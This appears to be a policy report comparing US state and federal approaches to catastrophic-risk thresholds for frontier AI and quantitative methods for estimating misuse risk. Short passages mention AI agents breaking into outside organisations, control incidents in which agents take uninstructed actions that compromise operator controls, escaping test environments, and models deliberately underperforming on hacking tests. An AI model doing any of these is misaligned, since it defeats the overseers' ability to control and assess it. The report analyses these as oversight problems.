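New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also resembles California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that across the states, the strictest proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

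California's law gives figures for the severity part of a risk threshold, but the tolerated likelihood depends on the word "material". One company might consider a yearly chance of one in 1,000 material, while another might require one in 100. The two could then agree that a model's risk was one in 200 a year but disagree about whether the law's definition covered it.

The industrial limits that Anderson-Samways and colleagues drew on could supply a likelihood for California's definition, but they differ by at least a factor of 100 for accidents with 50 deaths. Britain allows one such accident every 500 years for a cluster of industrial sites and one every 5,000 years for a single site. São Paulo's rule, extrapolated along its slope, allows one every 50,000 years. None of these limits counts serious injuries, which California treats the same as deaths.

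The definition also combines harms that occur at very different rates. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage, which is more than ten times California's figure. No AI model has yet helped anyone kill 50 people with a biological weapon. Setting the same tolerable likelihood for every catastrophe in the definition might be too strict for cyberattacks or too lenient for biological weapons.

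The definition also does not explain how to measure a model's contribution, such as what counts as "expert-level" help. It does set a useful baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore cannot dismiss its own model's help on the grounds that a competitor's model already offers it, which should limit the "risk creep" that worried the Frontier Model Forum.

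SB 53 requires each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that defines its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the framework, but it cannot block a model for being too dangerous. A developer with lax thresholds will therefore find the law easier to obey than one with strict thresholds.

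### How California could ask for more

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's general approach. It argues that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Later laws can then draw on what the state has learned.

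This is a reasonable way to learn which tests and safeguards work. It works less well for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because more evidence about models will not by itself show how many deaths the public should be asked to risk. If each company describes its risk tolerance only in words, the state may have little to compare after several years of disclosure.

Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed company frameworks should be. The state could narrow the gap, through guidance or by amending the law, by asking every developer to state the yearly likelihood at which it considers a risk "material", the tests it uses to judge this and the margin it leaves for error. If one company answered one in 100 and the rest one in 10,000, legislators would have good reason to question that company. California would still not be setting a limit, and companies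 might resist giving numbers that could later be used against them in court.

The law already requires California's Department of Technology to review some definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The review covers which models and developers fall under the law, but not what counts as a catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Both would help with measurement, since incident reports can show how often people try to misuse a model.

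### The federal hazard scale

A more ambitious plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would no longer let companies define what counts as dangerous. It circulated in November 2026 in a copy that names no author. The paper says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that a handful of developers write their own rules with almost no oversight. It proposes a hazard scale, federal examiners inside the companies and stricter rules for military AI.

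NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would write the scale together. They would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards required at each level. They would also test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into practice. The scale would be public, unlike the government's classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

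Examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether a model's safeguards matched its risk and protected it from theft and misuse. They would stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

The plan cites nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels as its models, but the AI scale would be stricter than either. The government would define the levels and the safeguards and send its own staff to check. The biosafety manual, by contrast, is only advisory, and the nuclear categories mainly determine how thorough a safety analysis must be.

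The plan for a federal hazard scale leaves several questions open. Examiners at different companies would need a common test and pass mark, and a rule for updating both, to put equally capable models on the same level.

The agencies would also have to decide how to combine ratings for different dangers. Suppose a model is rated at the highest level for cyberattacks and the lowest for biology. If the highest rating determined all its safeguards, the company would have to block biology questions needlessly. It would make more sense to set filters separately for each danger and base the protection of the weights on the highest rating, because a thief who steals the weights gets all the model's abilities.

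The plan does not include a tolerable likelihood of harm, so the agencies would set one implicitly, as the biosafety authorities do. Examiners could therefore confirm that a company had every required safeguard even if the remaining risk was too high.

The requirement to test the levels against real incidents would work better for some dangers than others. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations, so the agencies could check whether a draft level would have required safeguards that stopped them. They could also use the definition of a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. The definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise the operator's controls. There is no similar record of AI incidents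 involving biological weapons, so the agencies would have to rely on experiments and expert judgement.

Six months is very short for producing a first set of levels, since NIST's comment period for the uplift draft alone lasts 90 days. Biosafety is a more encouraging precedent, because its first containment levels took only about a year. The agencies could probably finish in six months if they borrowed from existing company thresholds, but they would have little time to test whether different examiners reached the same verdict.

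### Who would define the threshold, and who could block a model

Legislators have proposed several alternatives. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in mid-2026. In July Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let companies keep setting their own thresholds but add federal conditions. Large developers would have to write and follow a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, meets federal minimum requirements and takes account of widely accepted standards (Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). An independent auditor would check compliance every year.

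How much this would standardise companies' thresholds depends on the minimum requirements. If the requirements specified a tolerated likelihood, thresholds would become much more alike. If they only required a company to have thresholds, the result would resemble California's law with an audit added.

The bill would cover developers according to their computing power, revenue and spending, and an under secretary could raise those limits by rule. If the under secretary could not also lower them, rule changes could only reduce the number of developers covered, which would be a problem as algorithms become more efficient.

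Senator Mark Warner's bill on testing models before release avoids this by defining a frontier model by what it can do. The definition covers any model that shows, or that someone could modify to show, "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). A small company's specialised biology model could qualify, even if its training used little compute. Like other capability thresholds, this one requires somebody to decide what counts as a high level and a serious risk. It is also hard to know whether a model qualifies before testing it. The bill would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board.

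Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation in October, including mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A week later, she and Republican Senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal standards and test models more rigorously for security threats and the ability to escape test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Mandatory standards could contain a common threshold, though the principles would first have to become a bill.

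| Law or proposal | Who defines the threshold | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | Penalties for violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Each developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Annual independent audit |
| Cantwell's principles | Mandatory federal standards | Continuous independent testing |
| Federal hazard scale | NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies | Examiners inside companies, and liability for some military suppliers |

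The clearest power to block a model would come from a House bill that followed OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face in July. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Officials could use this power without an agreed threshold, which might be useful in an emergency. But if officials can act whenever they consider a model risky, a company cannot know in advance what it must do to avoid a shutdown.

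Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for pausing, restricting or prohibiting a model. It would apply if the developer had broken clear standards or if the model posed substantial risks to public safety. The first condition depends on existing standards, which a hazard scale would help provide. An official could then point to a required safeguard that was missing instead of defending a personal judgement about risk.

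The hazard-scale plan does not specify whether an examiner who finds weak safeguards could delay a release. But it would require AI for military and intelligence uses to undergo a documented risk assessment and independent testing before deployment. The Pentagon could presumably refuse to use a system that failed, but that would not stop the company from selling the same model to the public. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face civil liability, although a court can usually impose it only after harm has occurred.

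### Capture, state laws and capacity

Under any of these plans, companies might gain too much influence over the people who set or check the thresholds. Examiners who work inside a company every day may come to share its outlook. The hazard-scale plan cites bank supervision as a precedent, but a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they examined. Rotating examiners would be a partial remedy. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear power plants but moves them to another site after no more than seven years. A published scale would also help, because outsiders could ask why an examiner had accepted a missing safeguard.

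The pool of specialists is small, so people also move between the bodies involved. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves make it harder to find assessors with the necessary expertise and no ties to a developer, though they do not show that anybody's advice was biased.

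Political influence over NIST's centre is at least as serious a concern as industry influence. If the White House directs the people who test models, it could press them to clear a favoured company or find fault with one it dislikes. Congress could reduce the danger by protecting the centre's leadership and requiring the centre to publish its methods and reasons. It could also separate the tests from the decision to block a model, so that technical staff do not have to defend a political choice.

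A second dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would restrict state regulation of frontier models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the libertarian Cato Institute's response to Cantwell's principles, argues that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork would be costly, confusing and self-defeating.

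Londono's argument is strongest for measurement. If California and New York required different biology tests, a company would have to pay for both and might get conflicting results for the same model. The argument is weaker where the federal law sets no limit of its own. If Congress left thresholds to companies and barred the states from setting them, nobody could require stricter thresholds for three years. Congress could instead standardise the tests and let states require stricter safeguards until there was a federal limit. Developers would still face some differences between states but would not have to repeat the tests.

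The third objection is that the government lacks the staff and the methods. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another federal proposal, that that proposal's main requirements relied on things that did not yet exist, including evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and certified assessors. It expected these to take several years to build. The criticism applies at least as strongly to a hazard scale due in six months.

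The United States has controlled dangerous technologies before, which is the hazard-scale plan's main answer to doubters, but NIST's centre would need far more people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the centre and giving it a clear mandate for large-scale risks and its own facilities for testing frontier models. The hazard-scale plan also does not depend on NIST alone, because the national laboratories have weapons expertise that no AI company can match. In 2025 they and the National Nuclear Security Administration helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

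The agencies could also publish the scale in stages. They might start with cyberattacks, where they have recent incidents to test the levels against, and add biology once NIST has finished its guidance on measuring uplift. Loss of control might have to wait longer. Until those levels were ready, companies would keep using their own thresholds.

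## The classified US threshold for cyber capabilities

The US government has ordered one threshold for frontier models, but it is classified and covers only cyberattacks. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 of the order deals with frontier models.

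### What section 3 orders

Section 3 set a 60-day deadline for the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to complete two tasks. The first was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit such models.

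The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of Defense. The Department of Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in section 3 as a whole, and the order does not list it among those the director consults on the determination.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director determines the threshold, the status of each model, or both. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reads it as giving the director authority over each model's status, and expects the process to work as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking.

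Unlike crossing a threshold in a company's framework, designation does not require any safeguards. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. This early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, since defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

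Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as running up to public release. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could release the model to partners on 31 March, and the public might wait longer. The order does not set a date for public release or specify what happens if officials conclude that a model is too dangerous.

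### How voluntary the review is

On paper, a developer can decide whether to ask about a model's status, whether to hand the model over and whether to work with officials on choosing partners. The order also rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

But the government has other powers, and it used them that same month. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an export control directive in mid-June that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials then worked with the company to improve security before the models returned. At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually.

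Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that this amounts to a "soft compliance system", in which a company cannot in practice refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. That description fits the events of June better than "voluntary" does. But the pressure only works on developers that want good relations with Washington or are within reach of US export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, and notes that the order provides no new money.

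### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not say whether the benchmarks and threshold were also ready. Axios reports that the threshold and the benchmarks are classified, and that officials will share the threshold only "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework, but the White House chose not to publish it. The official said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

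Some of the contents leaked after officials met AI companies the next day. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. It called for high-security storage and detailed access logs during the 30 days, and for limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict a company's internal use of its newest model.

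This definition fits poorly with a threshold for cyber capabilities. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best available, the baseline moves, and a dangerous model could escape designation simply because competitors had overtaken it. The closed-source condition also excludes models with public weights, including the leading Chinese ones, even though a developer cannot monitor or withdraw such models once people have downloaded them. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported on 5 August that the administration was considering adding open models.

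In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had seen the final text at the August meeting but could not scan or photograph it, so they were relying on memory. The text had no process for reporting incidents publicly. One source said its definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

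### The case for secrecy

The administration has given little public explanation for the secrecy, but there are good reasons to hide the test tasks. If the tasks were published, a developer that wanted a low score to avoid designation could train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving similar skills intact. Published solutions could also end up in training data by accident, and a model might then pass from memory even if it could not break into an unfamiliar network.

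Attackers could learn from the tests too. A realistic test might use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or a copy of the control system at a water utility. Even a list of tasks without solutions would show which attacks the NSA takes most seriously. The pass mark might reveal how much automated hacking the agency thinks defenders can withstand.

These reasons are much weaker for a general description of the threshold. Companies already publish their cyber thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum's cyber report describes two common ones. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that the government also worries about models that can complete an attack without human help.

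### The case against secrecy

Developers cannot easily plan for a threshold they have not seen. To help, the order lets companies ask about models still under development, but in August officials encouraged them to submit models as close to release as possible. For example, a company might plan to release a model to partners on 15 September and learn on 1 September that the NSA considers it covered. If the government uses its full 30 days, the release would move to 1 October.

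The problem is worse for companies that officials did not brief. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that these companies may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Nolan describes a fear among smaller and open-source developers that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the threshold is too high, too low or unevenly applied. OpenAI's Astra, for example, was the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI publishes that threshold, so anyone can argue about where it should be set. People without access to the NSA's threshold cannot tell whether Astra also crossed it, or whether the NSA would treat a competitor's equally capable model the same way.

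Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. In a letter to the president on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories, who included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House for its criteria, according to 高.

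One of Mitchell's interviewees argued that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". That argument might apply to the framework, but probably not to the benchmarks, because US public records law exempts properly classified material.

Secrecy also stops other countries from adopting the threshold. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists US allies among those left guessing. The US could share the benchmarks with a few close allies through intelligence channels, but a threshold shared this way could not become the kind of international standard that ministers discussed in Seoul. Conner says it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose some of the early access that makes its tests useful.

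### Independent assessors

Mingyan (Iris) Liu, a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, accepts that the benchmarks will stay classified but wants somebody other than the NSA to run them. In the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Liu objects that the NSA helps set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it. With no independent check, an error could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

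Other regulators also both set a standard and apply it. The FAA writes its own guidance and approves aircraft under it, but manufacturers can read the guidance and challenge a decision that departs from it. Separating the roles matters more when the standard is secret. The NSA may also have an interest in the outcome. Three days after the order, Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An intelligence agency that wants early access to powerful models would be deciding which models to ask for. But the NSA probably knows more about attackers than any civilian body.

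Liu proposes federally funded research and development centres as the assessors. These centres depend on federal money, but outside organisations run them. Liu names four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for income.

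The officials named in the order would still write the benchmarks. When a developer volunteered a model, the Department of Defense would assign it to one of the centres, which would test it in an isolated environment and keep full logs. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would consider the report and make the final decision. Liu borrows this arrangement from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors write a security report and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk.

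The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reproduces Liu's rough cost estimates. The programme would need $30 million to $75 million in its first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for an initial 15 to 30 evaluations a year. Each evaluation would therefore have a running cost of about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. The programme would also need 38 to 58 staff-years annually, at most 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Department of Defense to buy from such centres.

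Liu assigns 20 to 30 of those staff-years to the evaluations, or roughly one per model. To finish within 30 days, a centre would need about twelve people working full-time on each model. That seems feasible if submissions arrive evenly, but several developers often release models within a few weeks of each other. Liu chose the centres over NIST's AI centre partly because NIST's centre has too little money and staff to work at this speed, and partly because it is not a national security body.

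The proposal would make it harder for the NSA to treat two companies differently without leaving a record, but it would do less about a badly chosen threshold. The centres are independent of developers but not of the government. All four named depend on the Department of Defense for sponsorship, so they might hesitate to tell it that its benchmark was poor. Their reports would also be classified, whereas a cloud company can read FedRAMP's security requirements before it applies.

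Liu would make one part of the system public by having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, such as a demonstrated role in critical infrastructure, enough security to protect the model and a willingness to log its use. Liu puts the cost at $2.5 million, plus less than $1 million a year for updates. Early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage, and without published criteria officials could give it to companies they already know.

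### A public definition with secret tests

The government could publish the threshold and keep only the test tasks secret. Many exams work this way, with a public syllabus and pass mark but secret questions. The table lists the parts of the US system separately.

| Part | Reported status | What secrecy protects | What publication would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and solutions | Classified | Accurate scores, and information useful to attackers | Anyone could repeat the tests |
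| Pass mark and testing rules | Classified | Clues about how much hacking defenders can withstand | Developers could estimate their results in advance |
| Definition of a covered model | Unpublished, with vague wording leaked | Very little | Critics could challenge it and other countries could adopt it |
| Review procedure | Unclassified but unpublished | Perhaps some security details | Smaller companies could decide whether to take part |

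To give an invented example, the government might define a covered model as one that takes control of a defended network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. It would publish the number of attempts and the tools and budget allowed for each, but not the networks. A developer could then build practice networks and see roughly where its model stood. Another country could write its own tests for the same definition, and the two governments could run a few models through both sets to check that the tests were equally difficult.

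A developer's practice tests would sometimes give different results from the official ones. A model might succeed in 45% of attempts on the company's networks and 55% on the government's because the government's were slightly easier. Officials could reduce these differences by retiring some networks each year and publishing them once it was safe. The replacements would have to be equally difficult, or the threshold would change without anyone announcing it. Liu's assessors could check this because they could see both the old and new tests.

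Keeping the tasks secret would not completely prevent developers from training models to fail them. A company that knew the definition could train its model to perform badly on anything that looked like a hacking test. Testers would have to look for hidden ability, for instance by retraining a copy of the model to perform as well as it can. They would need to do that under the present system too, because developers already know that the NSA is testing for cyber capabilities.

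This arrangement would address most of the objections on both sides, although the government would have to declassify the pass mark. A public definition could still miss a new kind of attack. For such cases, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed an emergency power in August, as part of a plan for public federal standards. The government could intervene against an imminent threat that the standards did not yet cover, subject to prompt court review.

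## From a tolerable probability to a measurable capability

A government that publishes a threshold for a hacking test, such as taking control of a defended network in half of all attempts, has to explain why it chose half and not a tenth. A shared method would start from a tolerable probability of harm and work out which test result corresponds to it. The calculation has three inputs, and assessors who treat any of them differently will get different thresholds.

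### The calculation

The expected number of harmful events a year is:

capable actors × attempts per actor each year × chance that an attempt succeeds.

An actor is a person or group with the means and the intention to attack. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by researchers who model cyber risks, explains that they separate the first two inputs because AI might bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often.

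Every number in this example except the limit is invented. Five groups each attempt an attack twice a year that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Each attempt has a 0.0001 chance of success (one in 10,000), so the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years. A new AI model then raises the chance of success to 0.00013. The expected number rises to 0.0013 a year, an increase of 0.0003. That increase is three times the limit of 0.0001, the most lenient figure that Anderson-Samways and colleagues took from other industries.

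With 10 attempts a year, the model may raise the chance that each attempt succeeds by at most 0.00001, from 0.0001 to 0.00011, because 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001, which is the limit. This is a capability threshold, but it depends on the number of attempts. The chance could rise only to 0.000101 with 100 attempts a year, but to 0.0002 with one.

The inputs can also affect each other. If the model's help leads five more groups to try, there will be 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.00013 chance of causing an event, or 0.0026 expected events a year. The model then adds 0.0016 events a year, 16 times the limit. A test of how much the model helps each attacker would miss most of that increase.

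### Why assessors need proxy tasks

The most direct test would be to give one group of volunteers the model and another group only existing tools, then count how many in each group succeed. To detect a rise from 0.0001 to 0.00011, the trial would need about 16 million people in each group. This assumes the usual 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist and 80% chance of detecting one that does. Even the rise to 0.00013 would take about two million people in each group. Researchers also could not let volunteers build a real weapon.

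Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which resemble one step of an attack but are safer and easier. Suppose the attack has three steps, which succeed 5%, 10% and 2% of the time. Multiplying these gives the same overall chance of 0.0001. If the model helps only with the first step, the limit allows that step's success rate to rise from 5% to 5.5%. A trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to detect that increase, which is far fewer than 16 million but still impractical.

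Real trials are much smaller. In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether language models helped 153 novices with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the group with only the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group that also had language models. The difference was not statistically significant.

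A trial of that size can reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 20%, but not a much smaller rise. In the invented example, a model that raised the first step's success rate to 20% would add 0.003 events a year, 30 times the limit. A model could therefore be well over the limit and still show no significant effect in the trial. Assessors have to combine such trials with other evidence and then estimate what success at the proxy task means for the whole attack.

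### From test scores to cyber risk

Several research groups have made such estimates through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied one step of a cyberattack on a large company, the creation and installation of malware. Forecasters in an earlier study had estimated that a criminal group without AI would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step.

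The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours per task. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if their AI model could solve that task but nothing harder. They gave a first estimate, discussed it and revised it. Seven experts finished, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

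The experts thought the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. Group A thought many criminals lacked technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, and that few criminals would know how to use a model well.

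This disagreement would have produced very different thresholds, even with the same limit, baseline and test. Suppose a standard had capped the chance of success at 35%. Group A's average estimate had already passed 40% at the second task, which had taken the fastest team 42 minutes. Group B's was still 33% at the fourth task, which had taken 244 minutes.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this approach to whole attacks. They built nine risk models for attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. The researchers broke the chance of success into steps, such as gaining access and moving through a network. They then estimated a range for the total damage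 by running simulations that drew random values from the estimators' ranges.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that could require 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

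The researchers compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, large-company ransomware and espionage, they appeared to lower it, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, and partly because of how the experts expressed uncertainty. The baseline included a small chance of extremely large losses, which raised its average. The simulated experts' narrower ranges left out some of these losses, so AI seemed to reduce the expected damage. An error like this could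 let a dangerous model pass, and Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

### From laboratory skills to epidemics

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that one person, or a group of up to five, deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The risk model has six inputs:

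- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could overcome the other practical obstacles
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti considered what would happen if a trial found that AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make an influenza virus, and AI could also help them produce a satisfactory attack plan. The number of people able to make a virus would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic, before any safeguards, would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance of an epidemic would rise less than the number of capable people partly because Righetti assumed the newly capable graduates were less likely to attack than people with doctorates in laboratory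 biology.

The increase of about 0.9 percentage points is 90 times a limit of 0.0001 a year, and the baseline alone is 15 times that limit. But Righetti's 90% ranges for the yearly chance of an epidemic were very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it.

The share of people who would try is especially hard to estimate. One of Righetti's comparisons was with attempts to assassinate US presidents, which number roughly 0.1 per million people each year. Public records also miss many plots. They include about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If the specialists are right, a company relying on public records could underestimate the number of would-be attackers by a factor of 30.

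Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's work. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. This supports the general size of the result, but the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards Righetti's. Some reviewers' ranges for the inputs did not overlap.

In a larger and more independent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected a model to match such a team after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

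Experts made the opposite mistake about the Active Site trial. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out. The median prediction was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters did best, with 16%. A standard would therefore have to specify who gives the estimates, and expertise in the subject may not be enough to qualify someone.

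The two surveys also show how much the risk estimate depends on the choice of proxy. Matching the virologists on a written test implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. After the trial with novices, which used models from only a few months later, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates for one generation of AI models therefore differed by a factor of about seven, though the comparison is rough because the people and the exact questions differed.

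| Source | What the estimate starts from | Who made the estimate | Main result | Disagreement or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, malware study | Hardest Cybench task solved | Seven experts, two later excluded | Chance of success rises from 25% to 30–35%, or 40–65% for a model that solves the hardest tasks | About 58% in one group and 33% in the other at the fourth task |
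| Murray and colleagues, nine cyber scenarios | Scores on two hacking benchmarks | Nine experts for one scenario, simulated experts for the rest | Expected damage rises in seven scenarios | Human and simulated experts sometimes more than tenfold apart |
| Righetti | Laboratory success and quality of attack plans | Author, with 11 reviewers | Yearly risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% | 90% range with AI help of 0.15% to 13% |
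| Forecasting Research Institute | Virology test score | 46 experts and 22 forecasters | Yearly risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5% | Experts and forecasters gave similar results |
| Parry and colleagues | Laboratory trial with novices | 77 forecasters and specialists | Yearly risk rises from 0.3% to 0.7% if a later trial finds a fivefold uplift | Middle half of first baseline estimates from 0.005% to 1% |

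### Dividing the limit among developers

A standard also has to specify whose risk the limit covers. Suppose five developers each release two models a year, and the limit is again 0.0001 events a year. If the risks add up, the total depends heavily on whether the limit applies to each model, each developer, or all developers together.

| The limit applies to | Each developer may add | The industry may add |
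|---|---|---|
| Each model | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Each company | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| The whole industry, in equal shares | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

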